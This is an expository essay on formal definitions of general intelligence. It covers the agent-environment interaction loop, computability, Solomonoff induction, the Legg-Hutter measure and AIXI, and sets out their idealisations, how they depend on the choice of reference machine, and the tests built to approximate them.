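# Defining general intelligence by agent and environment: the formal models and their idealisations

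## Agents, environments and idealised machines

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many kinds of task rather than at one. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, and computer scientists have tried to define it in a way that also fits machines. In one family of formal definitions, an agent exchanges signals with an environment and is rated by how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. In a much-discussed example, *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) took the common features of a collection of experts' definitions of human intelligence and turned them into a single equation. The equation adds up an agent's expected success over every environment a computer could simulate, and gives simple environments more weight.

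The mathematics behind formal definitions of general intelligence describes machines that nobody could build. The computers have unlimited memory, the agent is not part of the environment it acts on, and the environment does not change while the agent computes its next action.

### The interaction loop

A thermostat controls the heating in one room. At regular intervals, a sensor reports whether the room is cold, warm or hot, and a controller switches the heating on or off. The controller is the *agent*, the system that receives observations and chooses actions. The *environment* is whatever receives the agent's actions and returns observations, in this case the room with its radiator and draughts, and the weather outside. An *action* is a signal from the agent to the environment, such as "on", and an *observation* is a signal from the environment to the agent, such as "cold".

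With each observation comes a *reward*, a number that measures how good the agent's present situation is. In an example from Legg and Hutter that would suit a thermostat, the reward is 0.0 for cold, 1.0 for warm and 0.3 for hot. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter also considered building a goal into the agent, but then the agent could never have a different one, and explaining the goal in words, but that requires a command of language that even a clever dog lacks. Reward works like treats in animal training. It makes the goal part of the environment, so a tester only has to specify an environment. One drawback, which they acknowledge, is that an agent may score badly either because it failed at the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

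In the *interaction loop*, the environment and the agent take turns sending observations and actions through fixed channels, starting with the environment. The *history* is everything exchanged so far, for example "cold, 0.0, on; cold, 0.0, on; warm, 1.0, off". A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, for every history. An ordinary thermostat's policy uses only the latest observation. A better policy might use the whole history to detect that the radiator keeps warming the room for ten minutes after it switches off.

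If o, r and a stand for observations, rewards and actions, the policy π assigns a probability π(a₂ | o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂) to each possible second action, given the history up to that point. Likewise, the environment μ assigns a probability μ(o₂r₂ | o₁r₁a₁) to each possible second observation and reward, given what came before. In this formalism, the agent is its policy, so it can be a program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

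The Two Coins Game, Legg and Hutter's worked example, illustrates why the whole history matters. In each cycle the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 earns 50 cents a cycle on average, against 25 cents for one that always guesses 0 or always guesses 2. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81% of the time, and always guessing 1 wins in only 18% of cycles. An agent that keeps count of past tosses can discover this bias and change its guess.

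The same vocabulary describes chess, where the moves are actions and the board and opponent are part of the environment. Under other names, it also covers most of control engineering. Success in one environment is a poor sign of general intelligence. Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, played superbly, but a change in the rules of chess would have left it useless until its engineers modified it, whereas its human opponent, Garry Kasparov, would have remained a formidable player. Legg and Hutter therefore consider performance across a whole class of environments, the computable ones, which brings in the theory of computation.

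### Turing machines, and what they cannot compute

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave the standard account of computing in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). (The Entscheidungsproblem is the problem of finding a mechanical method that decides, for any statement of first-order logic, whether it has a proof.) A *Turing machine* has a finite number of internal states, a tape divided into squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table of rules specifies the symbol to write, the direction in which to move one square, and the state to enter next.

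A machine with two states, A and B, is enough to show one running. It is the first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, here with the states renamed. Every square of the tape starts out as 0, and only two rules ever come into play:

- In state A, scanning 0: write 0, move right, enter state B.
- In state B, scanning 0: write 1, move right, enter state A.

Starting in state A, the machine writes 0, moves one square right and enters state B. In state B, it writes 1, moves one square right and returns to state A. After four steps it has written 0101, and the pattern continues without end.

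Turing modelled his machine on a person working with pencil and paper. The tape stands for the paper, and the machine's states stand for the person's states of mind. Dresner points out in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* that only the tape is unlimited, because Turing took human memory to be finite and so kept the number of states finite.

A function is *computable* if some Turing machine, started with any input on its tape, eventually halts with the right output, however long that takes. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that this definition covers every function that can be worked out by following definite rules. Nobody can prove the thesis, since it equates an informal idea with a formal one. The evidence for it is that no one has found a counterexample, and that very different formalisms, including one by the American logician Alonzo Church, define exactly the same functions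 as Turing's.

Turing also showed that a single machine can do the work of all the others. He encoded a machine's rule table as a string of letters, and the string as a number; the number for his own 0101… machine has 47 digits. A *universal* Turing machine reads such a description from its tape and carries out the described machine's steps. An ordinary computer works on the same principle when it runs a program. In Quanta Magazine's *Alan Turing's Most Important Machine Was Never Built* (2023), the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora distinguishes this meaning of "universal" from a broader one, that the machine can run any computation anyone in the universe will ever come up with. Turing proved only the narrower claim, and Dresner stresses that even Turing's thesis was about what people can calculate, not about every physical process.

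Some functions are not computable. The best-known example is the *halting problem*, which is to decide, for any machine and any input, whether the machine will ever stop. The answer may be obvious for a particular machine, such as the one that prints 0101… for ever, but no method works for all machines. If a machine H could always give the answer, one could use it to build another machine, D. Given the description of any machine M, D would use H to determine whether M halts when it runs on its own description. D would then run for ever if M halts, and halt if M runs for ever. Given its own description, D would therefore halt if it runs for ever and run for ever if it halts, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

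Programs can also be used to measure how simple something is. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine, the *reference machine*, produce it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Changing the reference machine changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the size of the programs that let the two machines imitate each other. No machine can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Trying programs from the shortest upwards would require solving the halting problem to know which of them never stop.

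These tools let Legg and Hutter define a simple environment precisely, because a program can describe an environment just as it can describe a string. Computable environments can still involve chance, since the formalism requires only that a program can compute the probabilities. A very short program can do this for a sequence of fair coin tosses, even though no program can predict the sequence itself.

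### Cellular automata and the Game of Life

Unlike a Turing machine, which works at one place on its tape at a time, a *cellular automaton* changes everywhere at once. It is a grid of identical cells, each in one of a finite number of states. At each time step, the same rule gives every cell a new state based on the states of the cells in its neighbourhood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* emphasises that such a rule excludes action at a distance, so a change can spread only from neighbour to neighbour.

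The most famous cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised and which Martin Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, brought to a wide public. Its board is an endless plane of squares. Each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. The rules are:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A live cell with fewer than two or more than three live neighbours dies.
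- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

All births and deaths happen at the same time. Conway advised people playing with counters on a board to mark births in a second colour, so that they would not count a newborn cell as a neighbour too early.

Three live cells in a row make the simplest pattern that repeats, the *blinker*:

```
  start         step 1        step 2

. . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .
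. . . . .     . . # . .     . . . . .
. # # # .     . . # . .     . # # # .
. . . . .     . . # . .     . . . . .
. . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .
```

The two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so both come alive. No other dead cell touches more than two, so the row becomes a column. At the next step, the column becomes a row again for the same reasons.

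With a suitable starting pattern of live cells, Life can carry out any computation that a universal Turing machine can. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can tell whether a given pattern will eventually die out. Unlike the interaction loop, Life has no channels and nothing outside the grid, so an agent in Life would have to be a pattern of cells, subject to the same rule as everything around it.

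### Abstraction and idealisation

*Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) distinguishes two ways a model can simplify its object. *Abstraction* leaves things out, and what remains may still be literally true. *Idealisation* treats a thing as having features that it clearly does not have. One of the paper's examples is a standard model of evolution. It abstracts by following the genes at a single place on the chromosomes and ignoring the rest of the organism, and it idealises by assuming an infinite population.

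The models in this field both abstract and idealise. Legg and Hutter abstract by defining the roles of the agent and the environment while leaving open how either works inside. The Turing machine's unlimited tape, the endless board of the Game of Life and an agent that stands outside its world are all idealisations. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare such an agent to someone playing a video game, who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. They call such agents "dualistic", in contrast to embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on.

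In mathematics it is easy to go from leaving something out to assuming it is absent without noticing. Godfrey-Smith observes that a modeller who wants to leave friction out of an equation usually ends up imagining that there is none. Similarly, the notation for the interaction loop has no symbol for how long the agent takes to choose, and the environment does nothing until the action arrives, so the model in effect makes thought instantaneous. Legg and Hutter regard taking turns as no serious restriction. That is fair for chess without a clock, but less so for the thermostat, since a real room goes on cooling while the controller computes.

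Idealisation can still be useful. Without an unlimited tape, a function could count as uncomputable merely because some machine ran out of room. The idealisation also lets negative results apply to real computers. If a machine with unlimited memory and time cannot solve the halting problem, neither can a computer with less of both. Positive results carry over less reliably, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because a computable function may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. According to Godfrey-Smith, the error to watch for is pretending for convenience that a system lacks some feature, getting good results, and then concluding that the feature really is absent.

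The formal definitions raise two questions. The first is whether the interaction loop captures the core task of general intelligence or omits or assumes away something important. The second is whether conclusions about idealised machines carry over to physical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* frames this as the question of how abstract computation relates to the concrete computation in computers and brains. People who agree on all the mathematics still disagree about the answer. In *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant saw no point in pretending that Turing's abstraction applies to physical computers in any strong sense, since physics strictly limits them. Another, Noosphere89, agreed that every real computer is bounded but thought this irrelevant, because the design can be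 extended and what matters is whether the computer could solve the problem if its memory, running time and reliability could grow indefinitely.

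## How the interaction loop becomes a measure of intelligence

The interaction loop alone gives no way to rank agents. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares (2015) lists three questions that a scoring system has to settle: what counts as a possible environment, how to score an agent in one environment, and how much each environment should contribute to the total. The Legg–Hutter measure is one set of answers. It takes two of them from a problem Ray Solomonoff posed in 1964, in which the agent predicts but cannot act.

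### Predicting without acting

In Solomonoff's problem, the environment emits one bit per turn, and before each turn the agent states the probability that the next bit will be 1. Any Turing machine that writes bits in sequence without changing earlier ones counts as an environment. Solomonoff chose this broad class because he wanted a predictor that could learn any pattern a program can produce.

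The agent's score on a turn is the logarithm of the probability it had given to the bit that appeared. A perfect score is zero. In base 2, an agent that gave the bit a probability of 0.9 scores −0.15, one that gave it 0.5 scores −1, and one that gave it 0.1 scores −3.32. An agent that gave it a probability of 0 scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. With this scoring rule, an agent's expected score is highest when it states the probability it actually believes.

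That leaves the weights. If only one environment counted, an agent with that environment's output built in would come top without learning anything. Equal weights are impossible, because there are infinitely many Turing machines and the weights have to add up to 1. Soares's argument for favouring simple environments is partly a matter of counting. There are 2^N possible explanations N bits long, so a particular long explanation has to make do with a smaller share than a particular short one. Solomonoff's scheme fixes a reference machine U and gives each Turing machine M the weight 2^(−⟨M⟩), where ⟨M⟩ is the number of bits it takes to specify M to U. Each extra bit halves the weight. The total score of an agent A is

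```
SI(A)  =   Σ   2^(−⟨M⟩) · S_M(A)
           M
```

where S_M(A) is A's logarithmic score on M, added up over all turns.

The ideal strategy for this task is *Solomonoff induction*. It treats the weights as probabilities, which form the *universal prior*. After each bit, it discards every machine that would have printed something else and predicts the next bit from the weights of the rest.

Suppose U had only three programs. The first prints zeros forever and is 2 bits long, the second prints 0101… forever and is 3 bits long, and the third prints 0101 followed by endless ones and is 6 bits long. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. The sequence 0101 rules out the first program. The second has eight times the weight of the third, so the predictor gives the next bit an 8/9 chance of being 0. If the next bit is 1 instead, only the third program remains, and the predictor assigns probability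 1 to every later bit being 1.

People taking intelligence tests are expected to use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2k, which continues with 10, but also fits the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which continues with 58. Test designers mark 10 as correct, and their only ground for doing so is that 2k is the simpler rule.

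Solomonoff proved that if any computable probability distribution generates the bits, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. The convergence is also fast. No predictor can do better than chance on a fair coin, so even one that already knows the distribution can make errors. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a bound showing that if such a predictor makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E errors plus a number that grows no faster than the square root of E.

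### Adding actions and rewards

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the task to agents that act. In his version, an environment is a Turing machine that takes the list of the agent's actions so far and computes the next observation and reward. The weights stay the same, but Soares's second question, how to score an agent in one environment, needed a new answer.

When agents are ranked by their total reward, the ranking can depend on when one stops counting. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another earns 0.2 a cycle while it explores for 80 cycles, and 1.0 a cycle after that. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. After 1,000 cycles the second leads by 936 to 900.

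The usual remedy is to discount the future, for instance by multiplying a reward by 0.95 for every cycle of delay. A reward of 0.7 ten cycles away is then worth about 0.42 now, and one a hundred cycles away is worth almost nothing. Legg and Hutter rejected this for a universal measure because a fixed discount rate in effect sets a planning horizon, here about 20 cycles, and for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Five moves of foresight are enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They instead admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. Each environment then determines how much early rewards count relative to late ones, and the sum is always finite.

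The *Legg–Hutter measure* of an agent π is

```
Υ(π)  =   Σ    2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
         μ ∈ E
```

Here E is the set of all computable environments with bounded total reward, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward π receives in μ, averaged over any randomness in either. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ on the reference machine, in bits. The value of Υ (capital upsilon) lies between 0 and 1.

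The formula ranks simple agents in a plausible order. Deep Blue scores very low because it plays only chess, and chess has a tiny weight. An agent that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since even this crude learning works in a great many environments. An agent that remembers two cycles instead of one does better still. Foresight also raises an agent's score. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next cycle for more than five times the reward of two cycles of resting. An agent that looks only one reward ahead will never choose to climb.

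The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is not the same as its difficulty. An environment with an intricate structure that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but trivially easy. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because they want to reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor. Their example is a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and, for each one, asks "Yes or No?". "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player answers "Yes", but in this game the questioner then shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might answer "No" and survive. A good measure should still favour the sensible player, and it does if games with such exceptions weigh less than games without them.

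*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. This objection matters because, without the weights, the formula is only a list of scores in infinitely many environments.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

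The agent that maximises the Legg–Hutter measure is *AIXI*, which Hutter defined before the measure existed. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule for choosing an action in a single line:

```
aₖ  :=  arg max   Σ    ...  max   Σ    [rₖ + ... + rₘ]   Σ   2^(−ℓ(q))
            aₖ   oₖrₖ       aₘ   oₘrₘ                    q
```

The rule is easiest to read from the right:

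- q is a program for an environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that, given the actions a₁ to aₘ, make the reference machine U produce exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ. This is Solomonoff induction, adapted to environments that respond to actions.
- The bracket contains the total reward from the present cycle, k, to the last cycle of the agent's life, m.
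- Each Σ over o and r averages over what the environment might send back, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. They alternate because the agent will see each response before it has to choose again.
- "arg max" means the action that leads to the highest total. AIXI takes that action, waits for the response and repeats the whole calculation.

For example, suppose AIXI faces two doors and only two programs fit everything it has seen. In both programs, the first door always gives a reward of 0.5. The second door always gives 0 in the 3-bit program and 1 in the 5-bit program. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the chance that the second door gives a reward is 1 in 5. With one cycle left, AIXI takes the first door, because its expected reward is 0.5 against 0.2 for the second. With ten cycles left, staying with the first door gives a total of 5. Trying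 the second door gives 10 if it rewards the agent and 4.5 if it does not, since the agent can then go back to the first, for an average of 5.6. AIXI therefore tries the second door, as it does whenever more than four cycles remain. It needs no separate curiosity rule to explore in this case, because exploring increases its expected total reward.

No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with the weights of the universal prior, but a specialist may well beat it in any single environment. This optimality holds almost by definition, since AIXI maximises the same weighted average that defines the measure.

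Laurent Orseau showed that in some computable environments AIXI never comes to act optimally, however long it runs. This contradicts Legg and Hutter's 2007 claim that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, but it need not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

### Why neither can be computed

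The measure cannot be computed because it depends on K, which the halting problem makes uncomputable. AIXI faces the same difficulty, because it has to find every program that fits its history. Even if K were known, planning would be infeasible. If an agent has two possible actions and the environment has four possible responses, each cycle can go eight ways, so looking 20 cycles ahead means considering about 10¹⁸ futures.

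Some uncomputable quantities are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, although nobody can tell when the estimates have become good enough. Solomonoff's predictions are among them, but Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI, in its original form with an unlimited lifetime, is not limit-computable.

Leike and Hutter found two reasons why the original agent is not limit-computable, meaning that no series of improving estimates is guaranteed to settle on its actions. When two actions have exactly the same value, the estimates may never reveal whether the values are equal or merely close. The original definition of value also assumes that the environment will respond for ever, which no finite calculation can confirm. Leike and Hutter solved the first problem by accepting an agent whose expected reward is within a small margin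 of the best, and the second by defining value one step at a time. The resulting agent is limit-computable. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit-computable, since otherwise it could not guide practical research.

### What depends on the reference machine

Everything so far assumes a reference machine, but the theory does not specify which one. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. On one reference machine, the shortest programs for the environments are 2 and 4 bits long, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/16. On another machine, the lengths are swapped.

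| | Weights 1/4 and 1/16 | Weights 1/16 and 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (0.9, 0.2) | 0.225 + 0.0125 = **0.2375** | 0.05625 + 0.05 = **0.10625** |
| Agent B (0.3, 0.8) | 0.075 + 0.05 = **0.125** | 0.01875 + 0.2 = **0.21875** |

A scores almost twice as much as B on the first machine but about half as much as B on the second, even though the agents and environments are the same. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents, as long as the machines were simple.

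A change of machine can alter the weights by a large factor, even though it alters program lengths by at most a constant, a bound often cited as reassurance. Program length is in the exponent of the weight, so a constant number of bits becomes a constant factor. The 2-bit constant in the table gives a factor of 4, and a translation program of 100 bits allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

The choice of reference machine is harmless for prediction. A predictor with badly chosen weights favours the wrong hypotheses at first, but its predictions don't affect which bits it receives, and each bit counts against the hypotheses that predicted it wrongly. Switching to another reference machine therefore changes the number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant, even if the sequence is infinite.

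An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In the two-door example, suppose that on another reference machine, the program in which the second door gives a reward is 13 bits long instead of 5. That program now has 1/1,024 of the weight of its rival, so AIXI tries the second door only if more than 1,024 cycles remain. With a lifetime of 1,000 cycles it never does, and it earns 500 where it could have earned 1,000. Trying the second door once would have shown which program was correct, but AIXI calculates that the expected gain from trying it is smaller than the expected loss.

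Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any policy, such as always taking the first door. The prior gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent obeys the policy but gives no reward ever again once it disobeys. With a threshold of 0.1, AIXI assigns this "hell" a probability of 10/11. Disobeying is then worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it would bring the maximum reward if hell did not exist. AIXI therefore obeys as long as the policy's expected value is above 0.1. It also never learns whether hell exists, because an obedient agent sees the same things either way.

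Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then scores one third, while an agent that guesses at random scores one half. The exception is an AIXI that maximises only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment does not affect its choices.

A second construction, the *indifference prior*, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime and two possible actions. On the modified reference machine, every program begins with a string of bits, one for each cycle of the agent's life. Wherever the string has a 1, the machine sends the environment the opposite of the agent's action. All the strings have the same weight, so the mixture of actions that reaches the environment is the same whatever the agent does. Every policy then has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks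 ties.

Leike and Hutter call Legg–Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective" because an agent's score depends on the choice of reference machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when judged on an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can be made to score arbitrarily close to the maximum by choosing a suitable reference machine.

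They also showed that the fallback claim, that AIXI is at least *Pareto optimal*, does not distinguish it from any other policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this condition, because for any policy there is a computable environment that gives it the maximum reward for ever and gives less to any policy that departs from it.

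One could object that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, and hope their results will help others to say what a natural one would be. Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs does little to rule out dogmatic machines, because a handful of bits is enough to run the ordinary machine on a dogmatic one with a threshold of 0.1. Somebody would also still have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by giving each machine a probability that depended on how easily the others could simulate it, but no stable set of probabilities exists.

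Another repair is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a similar remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even meet this standard of performance by entering a trap, a part of the environment that it cannot leave and where the best policy is simple but earns little reward. The dogmatic AIXI explores too little for a world without traps, while BayesExp explores too much for a world that has them. Which fault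 is worse depends on what the world is like, which the prior was supposed to describe.

### Approximations and tests

Other researchers built computable versions of the agent and the measure. Hutter's version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to length *l* that run for at most *t* steps per cycle, but it is still far too slow to use. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also constructs a bad prior for AIXItl, the "Gödel prior", which prevents it from taking any action.

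A more practical version, MC-AIXI-CTW, uses a data-compression method instead of searching through all programs, and samples possible futures at random instead of searching through all of them. Hutter reported that the same agent learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. He called this a practical breakthrough that finally quieted the complaint that the approach was only a theory.

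The first test in this tradition, the C-test, predates the measure. José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced it in 1998. People or machines taking the test continue sequences of letters, such as "a, d, g, j" (answer: m), which has a complexity of 9, and "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d" (answer: d), which has a complexity of 14. To avoid the halting problem, the test uses Levin's *Kt*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a short program that runs for ever doesn't count as simple. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, explains that the test also excludes any sequence with two answers of similar simplicity. The series "a, b, b, c, c" is excluded because the next letter is c if the nth letter appears n times, and d if every letter after the first appears twice.

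Legg and Hutter's main criticism of the C-test was that it is passive, since the person or machine taking it never has to act. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built an interactive test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for random numbers. The test generates programs at random and uses each one as an environment. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, so the sampling supplies the weights and nobody has to calculate K. The test discards any program that runs for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, a crude substitute for solving the halting problem. One bit in each program determines whether the sign of all the rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

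Legg and Veness ran most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In the longest trials, of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as expected. Random behaviour scored lowest, followed by a simple agent that tracked which action gave the best reward, three versions of the standard learning algorithm Q-learning, and MC-AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI did less well relative to the others because it was slow to learn. The ranking stayed the same under small changes to the reference machine, such as a larger set of symbols. This is some evidence that ordinary reference machines behave better than the worst case, but Legg and Veness tried only BF and these variants, and they called dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem.

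It is also unclear where people would rank on such a scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that humans might not score especially high, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Veness cite a related interactive test, by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than simple Q-learning. They attribute this to the environments, whose random patterns suit algorithms more than people. This is reasonable, but environments drawn at random from short programs could have the same bias.

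*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) lists incomputability as one of the measure's major limitations. As another way around it, the paper suggests using games as the environments and possibly weighting them with the Speed Prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones.

Older tests in this line used minimal reference machines with no prior knowledge. The newest, by Hernández-Orallo, uses a language model. The "program" is a hint in ordinary English, its length is the number of bits needed to encode the hint under the model's probabilities, and its running time is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model generates. A typical item might begin "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", with the rule "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". This sequence would be extremely complex for a bare Turing machine but is easy for a model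 trained on human writing.

The test derives each sequence from a rule, so it can include questions that no existing system can answer. Of 151 generated items, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference machine. Twelve language models, including some of the strongest of 2026, then took the test. Their success fell as the estimated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a fitted success rate that fell below one third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest item was rated at 380 bits.

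The results include a small real example of the disagreement between agents A and B. With Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks above Claude Fable 5.1, because its fitted success rate falls to one third at 171 bits and Fable's at 165. With Phi-4, another small model, the order reverses, at 162 bits for Gemini and 174 for Fable. The gaps are small and the two reference machines certified different numbers of items, 51 and 38, so the reversal could be due to chance. The broad ranking from weak to strong models hardly changes. However, the test, like its predecessor, consists entirely of sequences, where the choice of machine matters least.

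### How Google DeepMind rated the framework in 2026

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, uses the Legg–Hutter score as a background idea and does not try to calculate it. Legg and Hutter are two of its fourteen authors. The report places human-level systems, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum, with AIXI at the far end, but says that this use of the score "is not literal". It presents AIXI as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

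AIXI is a learning algorithm that begins with no knowledge of the world, so its counterpart is the procedure that trains a language model. A finished model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A more specialised system might still beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, and AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks approaches the full set of computable ones.

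In 2012 Hutter wrote that AIXI was a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. Genewein and colleagues, in their 2026 report, make modest claims for the theory's practical value. They say it has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not tell anyone how to build a combustion engine. But they say training a large model to predict internet text resembles a limited version of Solomonoff induction, because good prediction and good compression amount to the same thing. The theory would add explicit planning, and they consider it an open question how far current AI agents already do something equivalent.

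The first shortcoming they give is that the framework is incomputable, and the second is that AIXI is not itself among the environments it can consider. They also acknowledge the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for someone who wants systems that are useful in this one.

They treat the choice of reference machine as a less serious problem than Leike and Hutter's results warrant. They note that people often regard the choice as irrelevant in the limit, but add that in practice it may be more than a theoretical nuisance. They also write that AIXI implicitly solves the problem of when to explore, since it explores whenever it expects this to be useful. The dogmatic AIXI follows the same rule, but its prior leads it to expect that exploring won't be useful.

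To remedy this, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it, so that the actual world shapes the weights. Legg and Veness considered something similar in 2011. They wrote that the best complex reference machine for finding agents that cope with real problems would closely resemble the structure of the real world, but they chose BF because such a machine would be far more difficult to build. It would also make the measure somewhat dependent on a particular world, and avoiding that dependence was one of the reasons for defining intelligence over all computable environments.

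## Whether interaction is the core task of general intelligence

The Legg–Hutter measure scores an agent only on the actions, observations and rewards it exchanges with its environment, so it rests on the assumption that general intelligence is the ability to choose actions well. Some researchers accept this assumption. Others hold that prediction accounts for nearly all of general intelligence, that efficient learning is what matters, or that observations and rewards are the wrong things to score.

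### The argument from existing definitions

The case for interaction starts from how people have defined intelligence. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) assembled 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including their own. They found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it relates to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. They summarise intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

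Some of the 71 definitions fit this easily, such as the World Book Encyclopedia's "the ability to adapt to the environment". Others don't mention an environment. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, and V. A. C. Henmon defined it as the capacity for knowledge plus the knowledge a person already has. Legg and Hutter object that Terman's definition leaves abstract thinking undefined, and that a library might be intelligent under Henmon's. They regard intelligence as the effect of reasoning, planning and memory, so a machine could be intelligent even if it succeeded by means no human has.

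They also argue from how intelligence is tested. Standard IQ tests are static, meaning they consist of one-off problems, so a fast learner with little schooling may do badly. In a dynamic test, the tester sets a problem, responds to the answer and sees whether the next attempt is better. Psychologists rarely use dynamic tests because they are expensive and the tester can influence the result. Using a computer program as the tester would remove both drawbacks.

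However, this consensus is weaker than it looks. Legg and Hutter write that practically all definitions involve an external "environment, problem or situation", and a sheet of number puzzles is a problem. On this reading, interaction only means receiving a task and giving an answer, which happens in a static test too. Legg and Hutter also report that static tests give stable scores and predict school results well. The definitions therefore give more support to the claim that intelligence is linked to success at tasks than to the claim that it requires repeated exchange.

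Legg and Hutter allow that a system might be intelligent in some abstract sense without pursuing any goal. They set this case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequence. That is a good reason to measure intelligence through action, but it doesn't show that intelligence consists in acting.

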